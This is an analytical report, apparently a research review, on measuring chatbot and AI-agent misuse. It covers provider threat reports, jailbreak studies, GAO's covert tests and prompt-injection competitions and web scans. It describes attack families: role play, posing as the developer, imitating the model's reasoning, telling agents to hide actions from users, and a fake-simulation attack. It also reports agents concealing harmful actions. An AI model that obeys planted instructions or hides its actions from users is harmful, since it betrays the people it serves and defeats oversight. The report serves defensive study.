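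Some of the bans were mistakes, so the number of bans is not a count of confirmed misusers. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. A year earlier, users filed 35,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed about 1,000 bans, or 3%. The rate may have risen because faster enforcement caught more honest users, or because the company reviewed appeals more generously.

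Child safety is the only harm category that Anthropic counts separately. The company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with a list of known abuse images. A classifier for material not on the list produced 2,018 reports, and another 193 concerned conduct such as grooming or trafficking. These total 14,825, and the page has no explanation for the remaining 254.

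About 84% of the reports therefore concern uploaded copies of known images. These uploads are serious, but counting them doesn't show how often people ask Claude to write or help produce abuse material, which is the misuse attempt a red team would test.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Anthropic sent NCMEC 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. A sharp rise in uploads, better detection and growth in the number of users could all have contributed to the increase. The 2026 figure isn't directly comparable because it counts reports, and one report may contain several pieces of content.

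### Anthropic's threat report of September 2026

Threat reports give a great deal of detail about what people were trying to do, which enforcement totals almost entirely omit, but the reports cover very few people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It divides them into seven harm areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

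The cyber cases include state espionage, theft for profit and activism. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used Claude to break into companies, copy customer data and demand payment. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, most of them connected with European politics, and got into at least 14.

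The people behind the nine influence operations wanted bulk text and help running an organisation. A French advertising agency had Claude write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 pieces in about 20 languages and took whichever political side the customer paid for. A Russian operative in the Central African Republic used Claude for radio scripts, staff contracts that demanded political loyalty, and rules for scoring employees.

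In the surveillance cases, Claude mostly did programming and analysis. A consultant in Mali used it to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Operators in China had it compile files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures, including scandals that officials could use as leverage.

Anthropic describes conventional weapons as a new category since its previous report, in November 2025. Four of the six cases involve software for weapons, including a guided rocket in Yemen that its builders test-fired, apparently without success. The other two involve buying restricted goods and gathering intelligence on a foreign weapon. The company has since launched new classifiers for weapons development, which could add cases to later reports even if misuse does not increase.

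The five biological cases show how hard it can be to decide what counts as misuse. They include work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and on adapting bird flu to mammals, which could help with vaccines or with weapons. Anthropic says that the people involved are working scientists and that it doesn't claim they intended harm. If misuse requires intent to harm, some of these cases may not count. But the users hid their locations or identities to get around Anthropic's controls, and the company judged the research dangerous enough to act.

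Many requests in the report would look harmless in a chat log. The Russian buyer of restricted goods asked for price enquiries and tender documents. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies asked for browser extensions and for repairs to a case-management system. Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but accepted many requests for the software that does the profiling. A tool that labels messages one at a time would probably classify these requests as office work or programming and miss some of the most serious misuse in the report.

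### Reports from Google and OpenAI

Google and OpenAI publish similar reports, but their cases come from different sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini models, so it can describe attackers who never used Gemini. Anthropic's report begins with what people did on Claude. An operation that uses several models could appear in both.

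OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, has eight case studies. Three are about scams, four are about covert influence operations and one is about what OpenAI calls "virtual targeting". None is about biology or conventional weapons, but OpenAI may have blocked such requests without writing them up, or kept the details private.

In its announcement of the report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI notes that misusers usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models for different stages. A provider then sees only part of an operation, such as a translation or a set of posts, and the harm category becomes clear only when investigators connect that part with activity elsewhere.

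### Why case counts and page counts are not frequencies

The case counts in these reports depend on which cases a company chose to publish, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic described nine influence operations, six conventional-weapons cases and five biological cases, but we can't conclude from this that biological misuse is more than half as common as influence operations.

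If a provider found 20,000 scam operations and 10 biological ones in a year and published five of each, its report would make the two look equally common, although scams were 2,000 times as frequent. To recover the true ratio, a reader would need to know that the provider published one in 4,000 scams and one in two biological cases, and providers don't release those rates.

Published misuse cases are few compared with enforcement totals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, or roughly two a month. Anthropic's threat report describes at most a few dozen operations from a period in which the company banned millions of accounts.

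There is no fixed ratio of cases to accounts either. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building a drone swarm, but eight of them did only ordinary freelance work. In another case, a single account was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to write a grant application on viruses related to smallpox.

Page counts are an even poorer guide to how common a type of misuse is, because complicated cases take more space to explain. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* gives the length of Anthropic's report as 154 pages and describes scientists who used the company's models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic claims only that the scientists used Claude in ways that could support such development. Five long, alarming case studies can easily make a form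 of misuse seem common and proven.

### Reported incidents and the Grok images

In 2024, Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google sorted about 200 incidents of generative-AI misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Many involved imitating real people, for example with faked images or voices. Most relied on features that anyone could use with little technical skill. Like any collection of reported incidents, this one mostly leaves out misuse that failed or went unnoticed.

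The wave of sexualised images that people made with Grok in early 2026 fits the same pattern. Grok is the chatbot built into the social network X. Users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, with short requests to undress them or change their clothes, and Grok posted the edited images publicly. Plain requests often worked without a jailbreak. Because the requests were simple and the exchanges were public, users could also see what worked and copy it.

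Outside groups used samples of Grok's public posts to estimate the number of sexualised images it produced. These estimates leave out refused requests and images made in private, and they depend on how the analyst defines "sexualised". They still capture misuse that a list of clever attacks would miss. A red team that tested only jailbreaks could have reported good results for a system that complied with the simplest version of the request.

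### Volume against severity

Sexual content is the largest category wherever researchers have counted flagged text, but the counts include everything from explicit stories about adults to the abuse of children. Volume can also be a poor guide to severity within a narrower category, such as influence operations. Anthropic rates these on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six. The French agency's 8,913 articles drew little response and reached only category two. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached category four because a radio station broadcast its material every day.

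The Malian surveillance system is a starker example. It would count as one account among millions, yet it could affect most phone owners in the country. Banning the subscriber stopped further work with Claude but didn't stop the system, which already ran on local computers with a different model.

An attempt on a frightening topic isn't always severe. The researcher who worked on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but stronger safeguards had confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical. The degree of automation doesn't determine how harmful an operation is either. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

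For most harm categories, including fraud, malware, influence operations and weapons, there appears to be no public estimate of what share of requests to any major chatbot seek such help. For cyber misuse, the closest available data come from 832 banned accounts that Anthropic analysed, which can show what those users wanted but not how common such users are among all misusers. A breakdown of the 11.4 million bans by reason would help, especially if Anthropic separated harmful use from breaches of its regional rules, but it would not show how much harm each account could have done.

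## How people try to get past a chatbot's refusals

Chat logs aren't labeled with the method a person used to try to get past a refusal, so researchers have to infer it from the text or look in places where people discuss their methods openly. Public counts of these methods are rough, and most come from 2023 and 2024.

### Jailbreak prompts posted online in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the first large collections of jailbreak prompts. The final version of the study covers 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, posted or collected between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 (9%) were jailbreaks, most of which the platforms' users had tagged as such.

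The researchers then looked for groups of jailbreaks with similar wording. They measured how many characters would have to change to turn one prompt into another, linked prompts that were more than 50% similar, and used a clustering program to find groups with many links. This produced 131 groups, which they call communities. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts. These lasted 42 days on average and involved two user accounts. The 11 larger communities lasted 208 days on average, involved 24 accounts and spread across seven of the 14 sources.

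The grouping depends on wording, so it shows which prompts were copied from one another better than it shows which use the same method. The 131 communities are not 131 separate methods, because several of the large ones use some form of role play or fiction in different words.

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept sharing and refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

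Prompts written to get past refusals grew longer during the year. They averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about 1.5 times as many as ordinary prompts, and their length peaked in each of the three months when OpenAI released an updated version of ChatGPT. People may have been adding tricks to get past stronger safeguards, although three peaks are not much evidence. The oldest and most widespread group of similar prompts relied on a single invented character who didn't have to follow the rules, and it stopped spreading after October 2023. The next group to attract wide attention combined several strategies, and its prompts were more than twice as long.

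People also changed where they shared prompts. Until August 2023, at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord, but from September more than 75% came from websites that collect prompts.

These figures are dated. On the one website that recorded each prompt's target model, about 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5, and there appears to be no similar public count for 2025 or 2026. Later studies suggest that the general approach has outlasted the original prompts. A 2025 paper from Rome, described below, reports that prompts in the 2023 style still worked in 7 of 22 dialogues with a small model.

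### How many people try

The 803 accounts are also a tiny fraction of the people who try to get past refusals. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults in mid-2024 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 28% had tried at least once to make it produce something it had refused. Among those who remembered a refusal, about two-thirds had tried.

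People in the survey tried to get past refusals for entertainment, out of curiosity about the chatbot's limits, or to get specific information, and these reasons were about equally common. Some people had harmless aims; one was writing a book with a gory scene. Others may have just repeated a question that the chatbot had misunderstood. Many jailbreaks are therefore not misuse attempts. The survey relies on what people remember and are willing to admit, so the true share could be higher or lower.

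### Complexity in two million conversations

If defenders kept closing off simple methods, jailbreaks in chat logs might become more elaborate. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for signs of this in 2.2 million conversations from sources including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference.

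One study counted a conversation as a jailbreak if a classifier that rates how offensive text is gave the user's messages a toxicity score above 0.5, and as a successful jailbreak if the chatbot's answers also scored above 0.5. By this rule, 110,229 conversations, or 5%, were jailbreaks, and about a third of them succeeded.

The researchers chose the rule because intent is hard to measure at this scale. But the rule counts an insult followed by a rude reply as a successful jailbreak and a polite story that gets the model to write malware as a normal conversation, so the results are better evidence about offensive language than about attempts to get past refusals.

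To measure complexity, the researchers calculated 12 scores for the text of 103,981 sampled conversations. These included its length, how varied its vocabulary was, how far a compression program could shrink it and how easily a language model could predict it. Jailbreaks and normal conversations had very similar scores. The largest difference was in length, but a randomly chosen message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from a normal conversation only about 60% of the time. Shen and colleagues found a much larger difference in length, probably because they studied prompts that people had shared as jailbreaks.

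Creo and colleagues also fitted curves to test whether any of the 12 scores followed a power law in successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful ones or normal conversations. None of the 36 combinations passed their test. They conclude that there is a practical ceiling on the complexity of jailbreaks, and that the limits of human ingenuity hold attackers back.

The result doesn't support that conclusion. Normal conversations failed the power-law test too, which clearly doesn't mean that ordinary chatbot users have reached the limits of their ingenuity. A distribution can also have no upper limit without following a power law, as is true of the log-normal, one of the alternatives the researchers fitted.

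A prompt's complexity is a poor measure of the user's ingenuity. Someone may arrive at a short, plain request after days of trial and error, and people can paste in long, elaborate prompts they don't understand. People also have little reason to write anything more complicated if simple methods work.

Creo and colleagues' evidence on change over time comes only from WildChat, which covers about a year. The toxicity and complexity of user messages stayed about the same over that period, while the chatbot's answers became less toxic in June 2023, probably because OpenAI updated its models. The team acknowledges that researchers or other skilled people could develop more sophisticated attacks for others to copy.

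The power-law test concerned how complexity scores are distributed across conversations, such as how many are very long. The researchers didn't label jailbreak methods, so the test also has no bearing on whether a few methods account for most jailbreaks.

### Families of methods in a student exercise

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) classifies the methods that 48 master's students used in an exercise at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that a research group at the university had developed for Italian and English. The organisers gave them tasks from a list of nine, such as obtaining harmful information, drawing out biased statements and making the model reveal a secret word. The researchers sorted 1,364 dialogues by hand into seven families of jailbreak and two additional categories.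 The students succeeded in 185 dialogues, or 14%.

| Method | Dialogues | Share of all dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play and fictional framing | 696 | 51% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 46% | 11.9% |
| Overload and distraction | 289 | 21% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18% | 14.4% |
| Misleading context or examples | 198 | 15% | 17.2% |
| Disguised or encoded text | 139 | 10% | 9.4% |
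| No technique (plain request) | 110 | 8% | 6.4% |
| False claims of special access | 100 | 7% | 11.0% |
| Triggers found by programs | 51 | 4% | 23.5% |

Of the seven families, students used role play and fictional framing most often, so it featured in the most successes (105 of 185), but misleading context had the highest success rate. Misleading context includes gradual approaches, in which the attacker starts with innocent messages and moves towards the harmful request.

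The gap of 2.1 percentage points in success between these two families could easily be due to chance, since its standard error would be about three points even if every dialogue were independent. They probably weren't, because each student produced about 28 on average and some were branches of the same conversation. The range from 9.4% to 17.2% across all seven families is stronger evidence of a real difference, but with that many families we would expect some spread between the highest and lowest by chance.

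Most dialogues had more than one label, so the shares in the table add up to about 180%. This makes it hard to credit a success to any one method. If a student combined a fictional role with persuasion and the model complied, the success counts for both families, even if only one was necessary.

Because of this overlap, the table also doesn't show how concentrated the attempts were. The two most common families, conflicting goals and role play, could together cover anywhere from little more than 51% of dialogues, if students almost always combined them, to nearly 90%, if they rarely did.

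Success rates also depended on the task. One task, breaking an arbitrary restriction in the model's instructions, had a 48% success rate, so any family that students used often for that task would look more effective than it was. Some tasks, such as extracting a secret word, were harmless and so had little to do with misuse.

A small research model may fail in different ways from a large commercial one. It is less able to decode disguised text, for example, so disguising a request could look ineffective only because the model didn't understand it. The students were also taking a course on AI and had only two hours, so they may have chosen methods they had recently heard about. Fraudsters with weeks to spare might choose differently. The exercise is good evidence that people readily think of role play, but the percentages probably don't apply to people who misuse commercial chatbots.

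### Thousands of tactics in real chat logs

In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers looked for jailbreak methods in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two sets of chatbot conversations whose users had not been asked to attack anything. They started with single-exchange conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. To remove plain requests, they gave the prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the 16,854 that produced a harmful answer. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 search the rest for those tactics and new ones.

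GPT-4 recorded 105,438 uses of tactics, or about six per prompt. After the researchers merged tactics with similar definitions, 5,688 remained. The WildTeaming list is so much longer than the list of seven Sapienza families mostly because its labels are narrower. A tactic can be as narrow as adding a content warning or wrapping the request in humour, and many such tactics would fit inside a single broad family, so a few methods could still dominate.

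The two logs had surprisingly few of these narrow tactics in common. The researchers counted 2,526 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,903 in WildChat. If the labels are consistent across the counts, 741 of the 5,688 distinct tactics, or 13%, appeared in both. Many tactics may be rare, or GPT-4 may have described the same tactic in different ways that the merging step didn't recognise.

GPT-4 may also have found tactics too readily. When the researchers applied the same procedure to three safety-training datasets that they considered not adversarial enough, it still found about two tactics per prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues asked the newer GPT-5 to name the techniques in successful attacks. It identified only 22% of the broad families that human labellers had recorded, and 26% when given the study's taxonomy. Their task was different, since GPT-5 saw the dialogue without the model's final answer, but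 people need to check automatic counts of methods.

The researchers' selection method also affected which prompts ended up in the sample. The moderation tool had no label for fraud or malware, so it would often have missed jailbreaks for those purposes. The second filter removed jailbreaks that failed against the test model and kept any plain requests the model answered. The logs date from 2023 and early 2024, and the WildTeaming figures are best read as a record of how varied users' wording was at that time.

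### Covert tests of four chatbots in 2026

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used chatbot platforms. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

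Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request or removing information. The investigators got past them with what GAO calls common techniques and obtained an attack plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. They checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. But there were errors, such as inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match the event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

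It isn't clear which techniques the investigators used. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists role play, encoded requests, harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones, and gradual sequences of innocent-looking steps. These would all fit the Sapienza families. But MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO withheld the methods, so the list may come from the report's general description of jailbreaking.

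Persistence also seems to have mattered. GAO sent more than 300 prompts to one company's model, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended.

The four tests show that common techniques could defeat the safeguards of all four platforms that spring, but they can't provide a reliable success rate. GAO chose the scenarios and the investigators could keep trying after a refusal, so the tests were not independent random trials. Even if they had been, four successes in four attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. MeriTalk reported that GAO accepted that the tests were too few for statistical significance and that they gave no basis for comparing the platforms.

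The tests also don't show how often real attackers make such requests, or whether a chatbot would help them more than a web search would. Anthropic raised the second point, and GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had led to 325 of the responses, and reported more refusals and safer answers. But OpenAI ran this check itself and reused the old requests, so no investigator could adapt them when the new model refused.

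### Why a few families recur

The same families will appear year after year, even if people constantly invent new versions, partly because the labels are broad. Almost any new story or character counts as role play or fiction.

Copying also favours methods that are already popular. When someone posts a prompt that works, others share it, adapt it and discuss in the comments whether it still works. Shen and colleagues found that prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Prompts that didn't spread widely tended to disappear soon after they were created. A newcomer is therefore most likely to find a method that many people have already tried, even if a better one exists.

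Some people try to keep their methods from spreading. Members of one Discord community asked each other not to post its prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

Trying a familiar method also takes little effort. A person who pastes in a prompt and gets a refusal has usually lost only a few seconds, although repeated attempts can put an account at risk. Developing a new method may take hours and still fail. This helps explain why many chatbot users have tried to get past a refusal but few accounts keep refining jailbreaks for months.

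Methods also transfer from one model to another. When Shen and colleagues tested prompts that people had written for ChatGPT, the best ones succeeded in 91% to 97% of attempts on four other models from 2023. The attack triggers in the Sapienza exercise came from earlier research on other models, yet they had the highest success rate in the table. That rate is based on only 51 dialogues.

Attacks can transfer between models because developers train them in similar ways. They train a chatbot to follow instructions, stay consistent with the conversation and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these goals conflict. Models can also understand languages and forms of text that their safety training barely covered. Giarrusso and colleagues link attacks that exploit conflicting goals to the first weakness and attacks that disguise text to the second.

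A developer can block a particular prompt without removing the weakness it exploits. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. But the most effective prompts still succeeded in 48% of attempts, and changing a tenth of their words raised that rate to 86%. A red team that reran only the original prompts would have underestimated the remaining danger.

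## Attacks planted in what AI agents read

The people in the previous section typed their requests into a chatbot. AI agents add a second group of attackers, who plant instructions in the web pages, emails and files that an agent reads. These attackers don't need an account, so they don't appear in the provider's counts of misusers. They can exploit whatever the victim's agent has access to, such as an inbox or a payment card, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets an answer from it.

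### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The test set of 2,679 successful injections described earlier came from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes that Gray Swan ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, not counting exact duplicates. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

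Each of the 41 scenarios started with a harmless user request. In one, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant wrote part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeded if that text made the assistant mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of its summary.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the concealment. Counting harmful actions alone would have given higher success rates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those cases, so its success rate was 8.5%, the highest of the 13 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%.

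The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per submission. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. Of those, 12.8% succeeded, four times the rate per attempt.

Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as shopping or email services, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Coding agents aren't necessarily safer in general, because their scenarios used transcripts of real work, which may have looked more like the models' safety training. No model resisted every attack. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

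### Strategies in the Arena

The researchers identified 27 strategies in the attempts. Language models described and grouped the tactics, and people then checked the final list. The average attempt used four strategies, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Strategy | Attempts | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a plausible reason for the action | 138,511 | 51% | 3.5% |
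| Telling the agent to act without informing the user | 119,485 | 44% | 3.0% |
| Posing as the user or an authority | 111,270 | 41% | 3.4% |
| Hiding the instruction in ordinary content | 103,305 | 38% | 3.4% |
| Imitating the developer's instructions | 81,879 | 30% | 3.6% |
| Imitating the model's own reasoning | 13,878 | 5% | 4.3% |
| Presenting the task as a simulation or fiction | 9,263 | 3% | 3.7% |
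| Appealing to emotion | 1,152 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The five most common strategies account for about half of all labels. If we treat each label as a separate observation, the effective number of strategies is about 14, a fairly even spread for a list of 27.

Success rates differ little between strategies, with 24 of the 27 between 3.0% and 4.3%. This is partly because most attempts combined several strategies, which pulls each one's rate towards the average. Success rates varied far more between models, where the highest was 17 times the lowest, compared with less than three times for strategies.

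Imitating the model's reasoning was the most effective strategy, but it featured in about 600 successful attacks, compared with about 4,800 for giving a plausible reason, because participants tried giving a reason much more often.

### One attack that worked in 21 scenarios

Two attacks with the same strategy can look different, so the researchers also searched for near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five groups. The largest contained 63 attacks, in which the attacker told the agent it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. No other group worked in more than eight scenarios.

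A rare strategy therefore produced the most versatile attack. A single participant wrote all 63 versions, and three of the other four groups also had a single author, different in each case. Without that participant, the competition might have found no attack that worked in more than eight scenarios. So the result shows that broadly reusable attacks exist, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many there are. It also doesn't show that the attack is reliable, because a scenario counted towards the 21 if any version succeeded there even once.

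### Fifty people and most of the successes

The 50 most active participants, 11% of the total, made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for the other 414 people.

The researchers say that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The influence is clear, but it could have come from persistence instead of skill. If the same 50 people led both rankings, their success rate was about 3.2%, the same as everyone else's. If the rankings contained different people, the best attackers could have had a higher rate, but the totals don't show whether they did.

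In either case, the 271,588 attempts contain much less information than the same number of independent attempts would. The published margins of error for the three kinds of agent are all below 0.2 percentage points, and appear to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent. Another group of 50 enthusiasts with different favourite strategies could have produced quite different shares in the table above.

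### Successes rose in line with attempts

For every model, total successes rose roughly linearly as participants made more attempts, with no sign of diminishing returns. For some models, the success rate increased partway through, probably when a participant found an attack that others could reuse or that worked in several scenarios.

This doesn't mean that participants kept finding new weaknesses at a steady rate. The researchers removed duplicates only if they had identical text and the same model and scenario, so an old attack with one word changed counted as a new attempt. If participants found one weakness and kept exploiting it with small changes at a 5% success rate, every 1,000 attempts would add 50 successes, even if nobody found a second weakness. The organisers also released new scenarios for the second main round, which gave participants new targets.

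The curves show that the models didn't become harder to attack during the competition, which is what we would expect if nobody repaired them. But when a formula for dividing red-team hours assumes diminishing returns, it usually assumes that each additional hour finds fewer new weaknesses, and the curves don't test that.

### Why attacks transfer mostly one way

After the competition, the researchers ran the 2,679 attacks in the test set against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, describes the same pattern in its blog post *Insights into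 AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, with attacks tending to transfer from stronger models to weaker ones but rarely the other way.

Some of this is a selection effect. A robust model stops all but the strongest attacks, so those that succeed against it tend to work on weaker models too. A weak model lets through many attacks that would fail elsewhere. The researchers also suggest that different developers' models share something basic in how they learn to follow instructions, and that the strongest attacks exploit it.

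However, the size of the effect is uncertain. The Opus attacks came only from scenarios in which Opus had failed, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would show how much of the difference remains. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which makes attacks look more transferable than if participants had developed them separately. A single rerun is also unreliable, because many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten.

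The pattern is still useful to a red team that tests several models. An attack that works on the most robust model is worth trying on all the others, while success against the weakest is little evidence that the rest are vulnerable. But attacks that work on robust models are harder to find. In the Arena, participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

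### The 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan had run a larger competition in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes across 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which over 60,000 succeeded.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, close to the Arena's 3.2%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the models and scenarios differed, participants could attack the agent directly in chat as well as through planted text, and they didn't have to conceal the result.

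Planted instructions worked much better than direct attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. For forbidden actions the gap was even wider, at 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates aren't comparable with the Arena's 3.2% because they are per session, and participants could make several attempts in a session. Participants also chose which route to use, so they may have used indirect attacks on easier scenarios. Still, the higher success rate of indirect attacks fits the earlier explanation that agents often can't tell a planted instruction from legitimate data.

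The two competitions had several other results in common. Attacks that beat robust models in 2025 also tended to work on weaker ones, and some near-identical attacks worked across many scenarios. Imitating the developer's instructions and imitating the model's reasoning were already common among successful attacks. Jailbreak families recur similarly in chat. However, the competitions shared a platform and perhaps many participants, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

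### What people plant on the live web

Competitions show what people can do when they try. To find what people have actually planted, Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the pages came from an October 2025 copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About half of the 31,206 matches were harmless text such as tutorials, which left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl data, roughly one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

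| Aim | Injections | Share of injections | Share of the 2,042 affected hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 91% |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 88% |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | 12% |
| Replacing the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 6% |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% | 7% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

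Site operators planted about 80% of the injections, mostly where a human visitor would never see them. Many of the injections aren't misuse attempts in the sense used here, since a site owner who tells AI systems not to copy a biography isn't trying to cause harm. An injection can have several aims, including disruption, and nearly all the disruptive ones were requests for useless output, such as random numbers.

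The wording was repetitive. The researchers found 363 templates, of which 54 accounted for 95% of the injections and 144 appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate therefore gives about a 0.9% chance that the next injection would use a new template. But copying makes this figure hard to trust. One template appeared 1,463 times on only two hosts, while another appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts, so which is more common depends on whether we count injections or hosts.

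Few of these injections worked. Khodayari and Acharya asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained 100 of them, in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a sentence was hidden, so the sentence looks like ordinary content.

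### Other measurements of the web

Google also published a scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Most were unsophisticated. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts, so it is hard to judge how much of the increase could be noise.

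In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a breakdown of the aims of the attacks it had detected. Irrelevant output was again the most common aim, at 28.6%, but data destruction came second, at 14.2%, and bypassing AI content moderation third, at 9.5%. One page contained 24 injections meant to make an automated reviewer approve a scam advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a deployed reviewer.

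The web measurements differ sharply on how people deliver injections. Unit 42 classed 37.8% as visible text, whereas Khodayari and Acharya could confirm only 236 of their 15,387 as visible (1.5%). Khodayari and Acharya included injections in the technical headers that a server sends with each page, which made up about half of their total. Unit 42 may also have seen a different set of websites, and it gives no sample size, so its percentages could be based on a few dozen cases or many thousands.

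Case reports confirm that some people plant injections for money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found, whose aims included fraud and stealing access keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that another security company, Zscaler, found. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. Like the providers' threat reports, these cases can't show how common such attacks are.

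### Why competition frequencies are not real-world frequencies

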